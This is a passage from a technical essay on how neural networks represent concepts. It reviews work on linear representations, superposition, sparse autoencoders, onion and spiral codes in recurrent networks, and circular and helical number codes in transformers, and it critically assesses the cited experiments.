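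The proposal has more content because Park and colleagues fix the inner product without looking at the concepts. They assume that separable concepts are independent across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, says little about its gender. From this they derive a formula based on the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors:

⟨p, q⟩ = pᵀCov(γ)⁻¹q

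The derivation leaves d scale factors undetermined, and they set all of them to 1 for want of a principle.

Park and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, mostly grammatical ones such as singular and plural. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, while related ones, such as different verb forms, tended not to be. They could also steer the model by adding concept vectors. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the male-to-female vector made "Queen" the most likely, and at four times that strength "king" was no longer among the top five.

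The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so most pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the pattern appears practically everywhere, even where the theory predicts it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues add that multiplying by a matrix like Park's can make random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability. The steering results support the existence of a gender direction, but they are weaker evidence that it is independent of other concepts, since an arbitrary vector would also barely affect most of those concepts.

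The method also has a narrow scope. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method needs concepts with two values and pairs of single words that differ only in that concept, and that no such pairs exist for truthfulness. A follow-up by Park and others, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, removes the need for natural opposites and handles concepts such as "is an animal". But the theory still covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem.

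Angles may mean more in the middle of a network than at its end. Since RMSNorm allows only rotations of the residual stream, two features that are orthogonal in one version of the model are orthogonal in every equivalent version. Yao and colleagues show that this isn't true inside an attention head. A head compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others by taking inner products. Suppose two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If we double the first coordinate of every query and halve the first coordinate of every key, all the inner products between queries and keys stay the same, and so does the model's output. But the keys are now (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with an angle of about 127 degrees between them. So within a head, researchers have no reason to prefer rotations to other invertible linear maps.

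### More features than dimensions

A language model probably needs far more features than its hidden vector has coordinates. According to the idea of superposition, it can store them anyway by giving them directions that overlap slightly, as long as only a few are active at a time. The hidden vector is then

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

plus perhaps a constant, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i, xᵢ is its strength, and n is greater than d. Superposition is compatible with the strongest form of the LRH, in which every feature has exactly one direction. It nevertheless rules out a rotation that gives every feature its own coordinate.

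The smallest example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.50, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.50, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, its vector's inner product with the hidden vector is 1, and the other two inner products are −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three features have strength 1, their vectors cancel and the hidden vector is (0, 0), the same as when none are active, so no map, linear or not, can distinguish the two cases. Even if the three features never occur together, they can't be set independently, so they aren't modular features.

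Some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound, which *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses as background, sets a minimum. For unit vectors in d dimensions, the average squared inner product over all ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself, is at least 1/d. Three vectors in a plane form nine such pairs, so the squares must add up to at least 4.5. The vectors paired with themselves contribute 3, which leaves at least 1.5 for the other six pairs, or an average of 0.25 each. The 120-degree arrangement meets this minimum exactly, because any two different vectors in it have an inner product of 0.5 in size.

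In high dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, but they add up. Suppose 100 features are active at equal strength, with random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Each changes the reading of any other feature by about 1/64 of its strength, and with random signs the total is about 10/64, or 16% of a feature's own strength. A researcher can still align two or three variables, because a few orthogonal subspaces fit easily in that space. But a swap will also carry along a little of every feature that overlaps with the chosen subspace, and this may not affect IIA if the output doesn't depend on those features.

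Miller and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting error. The part that comes from the intervention grows with the square of the intervention's size and with the average squared overlap between features. They also tried to reduce the overlap in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features halfway through the model's layers, with a penalty on overlapping features, then adapted the model to work with the autoencoder. Accuracy on school-level maths problems didn't change significantly, and swapping one feature for another became more precise. In one problem, replacing the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" gave a solution about Aquaman with the right answer, 624. The features overlapped most when there was no penalty, so they don't seem to become orthogonal without it. The experiment shows that nearly orthogonal features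 are possible, but because it modified the model, it doesn't show that ordinary models have them.

### Why a sparse autoencoder isn't a bijection

Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for finding features in superposition. The type that Miller and colleagues use computes a code z from a hidden vector h, and then a reconstruction ĥ:

z = TopK(Eh + b_E) and ĥ = Dz + b_D

E and D are trained matrices, and b_E and b_D are constants. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is a feature's direction. The code has far more entries than the hidden vector, but only K of them (here 20) are active.

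Both steps lose information. Suppose the columns of D are the three directions in the plane, each feature is read by its inner product with h, and K is 1. The hidden vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3) then have the same code, (0.9, 0, 0), and the same reconstruction, (0.9, 0), so h can't be recovered from z. The codes (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) also both decode to the vector (0, 0). Storing the reconstruction error with the code would make h recoverable, but the map still wouldn't be a bijection onto the new variables, because many combinations of a code and an error don't arise from any hidden vector. A researcher who changes one entry of the code may therefore produce a state that the encoder would map to a different code.

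Sparse autoencoders lack the guarantee that a translation adds no error, so a poor IIA may come from the features, the reconstruction or the alignment. But they can list many more features than a rotation can, and they don't need an algorithm to test. They select features by sparsity. Yao and colleagues explain that any invertible matrix B could otherwise mix the entries of the code, with B⁻¹z in place of z and DB in place of D, and the reconstruction would stay the same. A penalty on the size of each entry rules out most of this mixing and leaves only changes of order and sign. This doesn't establish that the network computes with the sparse features, and on the MIB benchmark features chosen from sparse autoencoders did worse than DAS.

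### Rotations without one direction per concept

Geiger and colleagues also claimed that if the LRH fails, some features will need a non-linear translation. This doesn't follow if the LRH means one direction per concept. Suppose a network places the four seasons on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Along the first axis, summer and winter both have the coordinate 0. If we tilt the axis by 20 degrees, all four seasons have different coordinates, so a single number is in principle enough to identify the season. But swapping coordinates along this axis still fails. With spring as the base and summer as the source, the swap produces about (0.44, −0.20), which is closer to spring than to any other season.

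Swapping both coordinates produces summer exactly. If the plane lies at some angle in a larger hidden space, and the other variables occupy directions perpendicular to it, a rotation can align two coordinates with the plane and reserve them for the season. DAS already allows this. So the circles for days of the week refute the one-direction version of the strong LRH, but they do not show that a non-linear map is needed.

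If the LRH allows subspaces of any dimension, its link to rotations holds almost by definition. Whenever a rotation isolates a variable, the variable's coordinates span a linear subspace, so the variable counts as linear. For a single variable, the link holds trivially, since the subspace can be the entire space and the rotation can be the identity.

The subspace version of the hypothesis makes a risky prediction only when it covers several variables at once and limits the dimensions that each may use. A network can violate it in ways that require different fixes. Subspaces that are not orthogonal require an invertible linear map, and superposition requires an approximate code with more entries than the hidden vector. No linear map can separate the items in an onion representation, which stores them along the same directions at different orders of magnitude, because they all share one subspace.

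## Onion representations in small recurrent networks

The simplest onion representation stores two digits, d₁ and d₂, in a single number:

h = d₁ + 0.1·d₂

For example, h = 3.7 holds the digits d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 7. No rotation can give each digit its own coordinate, just as none can for the decimal digits of a whole number. Adding unused coordinates wouldn't help, since every state would still lie on one line. A non-linear map can separate the digits by taking the whole part of h as d₁ and ten times the remainder as d₂.

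Other linear methods fail too. Suppose we want to replace the leading digit of a base number with that of a source number. With 3.7 as the base and 5.2 as the source, the result should be 5.7, so we must add 2. With 3.2 as the base and 4.7 as the source, the result should be 4.2, so we must add 1. But a linear swap computes the amount to add only from the source minus the base, which is 1.5 in both cases, so it adds the same amount each time.

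d₁ is easier to read from h than d₂. Subtracting 0.45 from h and rounding gives d₁ every time. But the best linear estimate of d₂ explains only about 1% of its variation over the 100 possible pairs, because d₁ causes nearly all the variation in h. To read d₂, one has to remove d₁ first.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that small recurrent networks learn a code of this kind, with tokens in place of digits. They present it as a counterexample to the strong LRH.

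### The repeat task

The networks in question are gated recurrent units (GRUs). At each time step t, a GRU updates its hidden vector by the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vector uₜ is the proposed new content, which the network computes from the current token and the previous hidden vector. The update gate zₜ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. Where the gate is 0, or closed, the coordinate keeps its old value, and where it is 1, the new content replaces the old.

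Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of one to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The network reads the sequence, followed by a start marker, and then outputs the tokens in order, with each output token becoming its next input (autoregressive decoding). When output begins, all of the network's information about the sequence must be in its hidden vector, which they set out to explain.

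The training set contained a million generated sequences, and the test set contained 5,000 that were not in the training set. The training set almost certainly includes all 30 one-token sequences and all 900 two-token sequences, along with nearly all three-token sequences, so the test consists almost entirely of longer ones. The experiment used five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 coordinates, and an answer counted as correct only if every token was right. The smallest networks repeated 95% of test sequences correctly, those with 64 coordinates 97%, and the larger ones practically all.

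### Subspaces for positions and for pairs

The researchers first guessed that the network stores each position's token in its own linear subspace, as the LRH would suggest. They tested this with a variant of DAS that learns both a rotation and which position, if any, each rotated coordinate belongs to. It learns the assignment because the subspaces may differ in size. Every sequence has a first token but few have a ninth, so a network might use more dimensions for the first.

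An assignment is a yes-or-no choice, which gradient descent can't adjust directly. The method gives every coordinate a set of probabilities over the positions, draws a definite choice from them for the swap, and computes the gradient as if it had used the probabilities. (This technique is called the Gumbel-softmax.)

If the base in a test swap is Q M R T and the source is K D A F, replacing the base's subspaces for positions 1 and 3 with their values from the source should make the network output K M A T. In the experiment, each position had a 50% chance of being swapped.

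The method works almost perfectly for the largest networks and fails completely for the smallest, so Csordás and colleagues tested a second hypothesis, that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. K M A T would then take up three subspaces, for KM, MA and AT. Pairs would be convenient for a network that receives its own output as input, because after producing M it could find the pair that begins with M and output the other token. This isn't a full solution, because M begins two pairs in M A M T, and the networks also repeat such sequences correctly. To change one token in the middle of a sequence, the researchers swapped both pairs that contain it, using a source that has the same neighbouring tokens as the base.

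Subspaces for pairs explained the medium-sized networks but not those with 48 or 64 coordinates, although these networks performed the task well.

### A scale for each position

Csordás and colleagues then looked at the update gates. In a network with 1,024 coordinates, the gates closed sharply and at different times. Each coordinate took in new content up to a certain position and then stopped changing, so different coordinates stored tokens from different positions. In a network with 64 coordinates, all the gates closed gradually and together.

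Under the update rule, closing the gate gradually can give earlier tokens more weight than later ones. Suppose the gate takes the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08 as three tokens arrive. The first token enters with weight 0.5, and the later updates multiply it by 0.8 and 0.92, which leaves 0.37. The second token ends with 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.18 and the third with 0.08, so each token has about half the weight of the one before. If the gate had stayed at 0.5, the weights would have been 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the last token would have dominated. For this task, the first token should dominate because the network has to output it first.

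This suggested the third hypothesis, that the hidden vector is roughly a sum of token vectors, with a different scale for each position. To test it, Csordás and colleagues replaced the token at position j by adding a vector:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

Here E contains a learned vector for each of the 30 symbols, the same at every position. The scale sⱼ follows a formula with four learned numbers per coordinate:

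sⱼ = g·γʲ + β·j + b

When γ is below 1, the γ term shrinks exponentially along the sequence. In the two-digit example, the scales are 1 and 0.1, so changing the 7 in 3.7 to a 2 means adding 0.1 × (2 − 7), which gives 3.2. With 64 coordinates, the intervention has 2,176 learned parameters, about as many as the 2,016 independent angles of a rotation, so parameter count does not by itself explain its success.

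The table shows the share of interventions after which the network outputs the whole expected sequence.

| Hidden size | Task accuracy | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
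| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The swaps for single positions are not directly comparable with the onion intervention, because the swaps usually change several tokens at once and the onion intervention changes one. The swaps for pairs also change one token, so the fairest comparison at 64 coordinates is 0.87 against 0.01, which is still a large difference.

When Csordás and colleagues fixed both γ and β at 1, accuracy at 64 coordinates fell to 0.21, which shows that the learned scales matter. Because the scale still grows by 1 at each step when β = 1, this test doesn't show how well the intervention would do with no dependence on position.

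### Reading by peeling

In the onion code, each token has the same direction at every position. To read the tokens, one identifies the largest, subtracts it, and repeats this on what remains.

Csordás and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy model whose scales are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. Let the vector for A be (1, 0) and the vector for B be (0, 1). The sequence B A B becomes

(0, 1) + 0.4·(1, 0) + 0.16·(0, 1) = (0.40, 1.16)

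B's coordinate is larger, so the first token is B. Subtracting (0, 1) leaves (0.40, 0.16), so the next token is A. Subtracting 0.4·(1, 0) leaves (0, 0.16), so the last token is B. A GRU can do the same because it receives each output token as its next input and can then subtract that token's contribution from the hidden vector.

The ratio between scales must be below one half. At 0.4, all later tokens together can contribute at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67, so they can't outweigh the first. At 0.6, the sequence B A A A gives A a total of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 ≈ 1.18, compared with 1 for B, and the decoder would wrongly start with A. In the toy model, training adjusted only the token vectors and the output layer, and all five copies repeated every validation sequence correctly.

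A trained GRU probably doesn't follow this pattern exactly. With a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007. In the 16-bit bf16 format, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding would erase the ninth token in a coordinate of that size. Yet the networks could use onion codes even in this format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network combines many redundant coordinates, but leave open how many tokens such a code can hold.

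They also trained several decoders to recover the sequence from the final hidden vector. For comparison, they did the same with GRUs trained to repeat sequences without seeing their own output. The results are for 64 coordinates.

| Decoder | GRU trained with feedback | GRU trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Small non-linear network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
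| New GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Peeling decoder | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Decoders that receive their own output as input, or subtract each token as they decode it, read the hidden vector almost perfectly. The others do badly, but only on networks trained with feedback. A GRU without feedback recovered a quarter of the sequences, so Csordás and colleagues go too far in concluding that a decoder without feedback cannot possibly read an onion representation. The peeling decoder is also a fixed function of the hidden vector, so a large enough network could carry out the same subtractions internally. The table shows only that these particular decoders, trained in this way, didn't learn to do this.

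### In what sense the code is non-linear

To explain why the code is called non-linear, we have to distinguish between writing, editing and reading. The code may seem linear because the hidden vector is a sum of scaled token vectors and the intervention only adds a vector.

In an onion code, the hidden vector is a weighted sum of vectors for the features that are present. Each is a yes-or-no feature of the form "symbol A is at position 3", so 30 symbols and nine positions give 270 features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which features combine by addition, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover them. An onion code has linear representation without linear accessibility.

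Editing is also linear if the token to remove is known. The vector that turns A into B at position 3 is the same whatever the other tokens are. The code therefore fits two of the three senses of linearity that Park and colleagues distinguish, since differences between matching pairs are parallel and adding a fixed vector changes the token. It doesn't fit the third, because a linear probe can't measure the token. But an interchange intervention requires reading the tokens to exchange from the two hidden vectors, which is a non-linear step. The onion intervention avoids this step because the researcher supplies both tokens.

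Lee and colleagues still list the onion code among the counterexamples to the strong LRH, which is fair if the hypothesis requires a separate direction for each feature. In a pure onion code, the vectors for A at position 1 and A at position 3 share a direction and differ only in length. The code is an extreme form of superposition, in which some features overlap completely instead of slightly.

The onion intervention doesn't require the code to be this pure, however, because every coordinate has its own scales. Suppose that two coordinates store numbers a and b at two successive positions, and that the scale falls as 0.9, 0.81 in one coordinate and as 0.5, 0.25 in the other:

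(x, y) = (0.9a + 0.81b, 0.5a + 0.25b)

Both coordinates fade along the sequence, as in an onion representation, but they give two equations in a and b, so a linear map can recover both numbers exactly. If the coordinates faded at the same rate, the equations would be multiples of each other and no linear map could separate the numbers. The more the rates differ, the closer the code comes to a linear one. In the small GRU the gates close at the same time, which suggests similar rates, but we can't infer how similar they are from the accuracy of the intervention.

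### The onion code as a translation

Csordás and colleagues also describe the code as a change of variables. The peeling decoder reads tokens i₁ to i_L from a hidden vector of a sequence of length L. The new variables are the vectors for these tokens, and a remainder:

r = h − (s₁ ⊙ E[i₁] + … + s_L ⊙ E[i_L])

(The sum in their formula starts at the second token, which must be a mistake, because the inverse adds all of them back.) The inverse recovers h by scaling the token vectors and adding the remainder. Replacing one token's vector with another's in these variables has exactly the same effect as the onion intervention if the decoder has identified the tokens correctly.

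The inverse always returns h exactly, because the remainder absorbs whatever the decoder gets wrong. The paper is therefore wrong to say that the inverse is imperfect because the decoder is right only 98% of the time. However, some combinations of the new variables don't correspond to any state. In the two-digit example, 3.7 has the new variables 3, 7 and a remainder of 0. If we change the remainder to 0.5, the inverse gives 4.2, whose new variables are 4, 2 and 0. So no state has the variables 3, 7 and 0.5. A sparse autoencoder with its error stored alongside has the same defect.

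The map is therefore only approximately a bijective translation. This may not matter much for ordinary sequences, since replacing one token usually produces a state that decodes to the intended sequence. To that extent, the tokens behave as modular features.

The interesting result is that one set of token vectors, with a simple rule for scaling them, is nearly enough to separate the tokens. Some map from hidden vectors to tokens, possibly non-linear, must exist for any network that repeats every sequence correctly, because different sequences must lead to different hidden vectors.

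### Whether DAS missed a subspace

A low DAS score can mean that the network has no suitable subspaces or that training failed to find them. Csordás and colleagues address this ambiguity with the GRUs trained without feedback, which receive a blank token at every output step. The table gives the same three intervention scores for these networks.

| Hidden size | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
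|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

At 64 coordinates, DAS finds subspaces for pairs in the network without feedback but not in the one with feedback. The method can therefore work at this size, which makes its failure on the original network more informative. According to one passage in the paper, subspaces for pairs were successful at all sizes, but the score of 0.18 at 48 coordinates contradicts this. The network without feedback also performs worst at that size (a new decoder of the same kind recovers 77% of its sequences), so the control provides little evidence about the smallest networks.

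Even at 64 coordinates, the control shows only that DAS can find subspaces in another network. The decoders provide separate evidence because a linear decoder, unlike DAS, does not require the subspaces to be orthogonal. If tokens occupied non-orthogonal subspaces and each token were linearly readable within its subspace, a linear decoder should have recovered them, but it scored 0.01. A non-linear decoder could also have decoded a more complicated code inside each subspace, but it scored 0.04.

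These scores count a sequence only if every token is correct, so the decoders may still recover some tokens. A decoder that got each token right 43% of the time, independently, would also score about 0.01 on sequences of four to nine tokens. In the two-digit example, rounding recovers the leading digit perfectly, and a linear decoder may similarly recover the first token or two of an onion. The evidence is against a set of linear subspaces that covers the whole sequence, but it doesn't rule out one that covers only the opening tokens.

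### Why the onion intervention also works in large networks

The onion intervention scored 0.94 on the largest GRUs, where each position has its own linear subspace. So a high score isn't by itself evidence of an onion code.

To see why, suppose there are two positions, and position 1 uses only one coordinate while position 2 uses only another. The scales should then be (1, 0) for position 1 and (0, 1) for position 2. The formula for sⱼ can produce these exactly without its exponential term, by setting the scale to 2 − j in the first coordinate and j − 1 in the second. With nine positions, the formula can no longer reproduce every pattern of sharp switching, but Csordás and colleagues suggest that it can come close by combining many coordinates that fade at different rates.

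The formula does not fit every network. On the 64-coordinate network without feedback, it scored 0.41, while subspaces for pairs scored 0.95. The peeling decoder is less discriminating, since it recovered 96% of sequences from the same network. The case for an onion code in the small GRUs therefore depends on the combination of the onion intervention succeeding, the linear methods failing, and the gates closing together.

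There is also no clean switch from one code to the other. In networks with 128 coordinates, a linear decoder recovered 31% of sequences, the small non-linear network recovered 55%, and subspaces for pairs scored 0.54. These networks may mix the two codes, with coordinates that fade at rates different enough to separate some, but not all, positions linearly.

### Why a small network might use this code

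Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of directions. A network that used a separate direction for every symbol at every position would need to distinguish 270 directions (they say 300), whereas an onion code needs only 30 directions at different scales.

This explanation is plausible, but a network doesn't need 270 perpendicular directions to keep positions apart. Nine equal subspaces in 64 coordinates would have seven dimensions each, enough to distinguish 30 points. The total amount of information isn't a problem either, since nine tokens from 30 symbols carry about 44 bits, less than one bit per coordinate even in the smallest network. The 64-coordinate networks without feedback, which performed the task perfectly, show that a code accessible to linear decoders is possible at this size.

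Whether a network uses the onion code depends on feedback as well as size. Feedback makes the code usable because it lets the network subtract each token after producing it. At 48 coordinates, the smallest size, networks with feedback did much better than those without it. Larger networks can use subspaces with or without feedback, but small ones benefit from a code that reuses the same directions.

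Other work on recurrent networks supports the idea that storing information over time uses up space. In *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* (2026), Sharma, Proca and colleagues trained recurrent networks to recall inputs after a delay. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), networks whose hidden vectors had two coordinates kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with a longer delay. With a delay of two, a network must hold three successive values of each feature, so keeping two features means storing six values.

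Those networks tended to save space by dropping some features. A network that has to repeat every token can't drop any, so training pushes it harder to pack several tokens into the same directions. But a shortage of space doesn't determine how the network packs them.

### A later test with English words

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tested the onion code in an LSTM, another gated recurrent network. An LSTM carries two vectors between steps, a hidden state and a cell state for longer-term memory. Each had 128 coordinates in this study. One LSTM read a word as a sequence of phonemes, or speech sounds, and a second repeated it. The network had learned the 30,000 most frequent English words, built from 42 phonemes.

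They measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The change got smaller along the word, as an onion code predicts, while in untrained networks it stayed about the same. But the direction of the change for a given phoneme depended on its position in the word. Directions were similar at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates as the position advances. They grouped the coordinates in pairs and rotated each pair by an angle proportional to the position, at a rate learned for that pair. They then replaced one phoneme in a word and checked whether the network produced the whole expected sequence. A pseudoword here is a real word with a phoneme replaced at random.

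| Edit | DAS, single positions | DAS, pairs | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to pseudoword | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Pseudoword to real word | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Real word to real word | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The methods rank in the same order as in the small GRUs, but the last row complicates the conclusion that positions have no subspaces of their own, because DAS is right more than half the time when both words are real. The low scores in the other rows must partly reflect how the network handles strange words. Even the spiral intervention improved from 0.72 to 0.87 when the researchers excluded words with three-phoneme combinations that never occur in the training words.

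The spiral seems to do better because it turns as well as shrinks. Adding rotation to a purely exponential decay raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, and the resulting spiral still has fewer parameters than the onion formula. Vectors fitted separately for each position reached 0.77, so the spiral achieves most of the accuracy possible with this kind of edit. There is less evidence for the exponential shape, since a scale that changes by a constant amount per position scored 0.66, about the same as the exponential decay or the onion formula.

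A turning code is also closer to a linear one than a pure onion is. If the vectors at two positions are perpendicular, a rotation can assign them to different coordinates. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the turn per position grows towards a right angle in larger networks. If it does, that would connect the spiral with the separate subspaces of the large GRUs. They studied only one trained network, so their results don't show whether other sizes or architectures learn the same code.

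They found the code in the cell state. Editing the cell state alone worked almost as well as editing both vectors, and editing the hidden state alone never worked. They also looked for a counterpart in the brain, using 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine people listening to sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next got smaller over the course of a word, even between phonemes that were about equally predictable. This is a correlation, and the data were too sparse to test for a rotation.

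As of October 2026, there seem to be no published tests of onion codes in transformers or state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, and no independent replications of the original GRU experiment. Csordás and colleagues suspect that such codes can arise in both architectures, since a large language model must also fit many features into a comparatively small residual stream. They acknowledge, however, that an onion code is suited to recalling a sequence in forward or reverse order, not to looking up an arbitrary item. A transformer also has less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because attention can read the hidden vector of each earlier token.

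## Circles, helices and curved manifolds in transformers

Researchers have found concepts in transformers arranged on circles, helices and other curves. A concept that takes up more than one direction doesn't by itself require a non-linear translation, though papers often call such representations non-linear. An alignment already maps each block of coordinates to the value of a variable, and that map can be non-linear. If a rotation can move the whole curve into a block that isn't needed to encode any other variable, it isolates the variable, however much the curve bends inside the block.

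### Othello and the choice of variable

The Othello network is the best-known example of a linear code mistaken for a non-linear one. Li and colleagues had concluded that its code for the board was non-linear, but Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is linear when the discs are labelled "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move.

A little arithmetic shows how both results can be right. For an occupied square, let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

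c = m·t

Suppose the network stores m and t along perpendicular directions. A linear probe can read either one, but no linear probe gets the colour right for all four combinations, because the colour is the product of m and t. A non-linear probe can get it right by doing the multiplication itself.

Linear swaps have the same problem. Suppose we want to give a square the colour it has in another game without changing whose turn it is. If the base is (m, t) = (1, 1) and the source is (1, −1), the disc should turn from black to white, so m must fall by 2. If we exchange the two states, the disc should turn from white to black, and m must again fall by 2. But the source minus the base is (0, −2) in the first case and (0, 2) in the second, so a linear swap would make opposite changes and can't be right both times.

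The same hidden vector therefore has a linear code for one variable and a non-linear code for the other. "Mine" and "yours" are probably more useful to the network than black and white, because a legal move in Othello has to trap the opponent's discs. A single rule in terms of "mine" and "yours" covers both players, while a rule in terms of black and white needs two versions.

### Days and months on circles

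In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use their circular representations of days and months, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

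GPT-2 has the circles too, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

In the other two models, the researchers took the hidden vector at the day's token and fitted a linear map from its five leading principal components to a unit circle, with day number d at the angle 2πd/7. They then moved the model's point on the circle to another day and set the rest of the hidden vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden vector. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answers depended on the angle. So the plane carries enough information to set the day. But because they averaged away everything else at that token, the experiment doesn't show that one can change the day and keep the other variables.

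No single vector moves every day on this circle to the next day. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at steps of 51.4 degrees, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The step from Monday to Tuesday is the vector (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies outside the circle and is still closer to Thursday than to Friday.

As with the circle of seasons, though, a rotation can isolate the whole plane, and Engels and colleagues agree in a footnote that their features are linear in this sense. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. This criterion applies within a feature's subspace, so a rotation can still isolate an irreducible feature.

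Reading the day as a single number requires the angle, which is a non-linear function of the two coordinates. We can replace the coordinates with this angle and the distance from the centre, a change that is reversible everywhere except at the centre. Zaghw and colleagues proved that changing coordinates within one variable's block preserves every constructive abstraction on those blocks. The angle therefore makes the variable easier to read, but it doesn't let the network implement any algorithm that the rotation alone ruled out.

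### The circle and the calculation

Moving a month's point on its circle changes one input to the sum, so it doesn't reveal how the model adds. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B places months on a circle but doesn't add by going round it. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It computes the sum with circles of periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and it uses the same mechanism for other additions. Interventions on the month's circle can't distinguish this algorithm from one that adds on the 12-month circle, because both give the same answer for any month swapped in.

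Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to improve the decimal circles directly. They trained a small add-on to move the two inputs' points closer to ideal circles, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on month questions with sums up to 96 rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training on the answers.

But when they copied the sharpened points from the trained model into the original one, accuracy reached only 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size did no better. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. This shows that improving the subspace with the neatest geometry isn't enough to correct the behaviour. It doesn't support a non-linear translation, because all of these subspaces are linear.

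### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They modelled the hidden vector for a number a as

h = C·B(a)

where B(a) contains the number a itself and, for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). The matrix C places these quantities in the hidden space. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and this is a helix with four circles.

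The curve bends a great deal but lies in at most eight dimensions, because B(a) has nine entries and one of them, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number. A rotation can move those dimensions into eight coordinates. Swapping all eight coordinates changes a from 7 to 12 exactly. If we swapped only the direction that represents a itself, the result would match no number, because the circle with period 10 would still be at the position for a last digit of 7 and the entry for period 2 would still indicate an odd number.

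Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the hidden vector at that number's token with the fitted vector for the right one, and measured how much the score (logit) of the right answer rose. The table gives the increase at the best layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Actual hidden vector | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial with nine terms |
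|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
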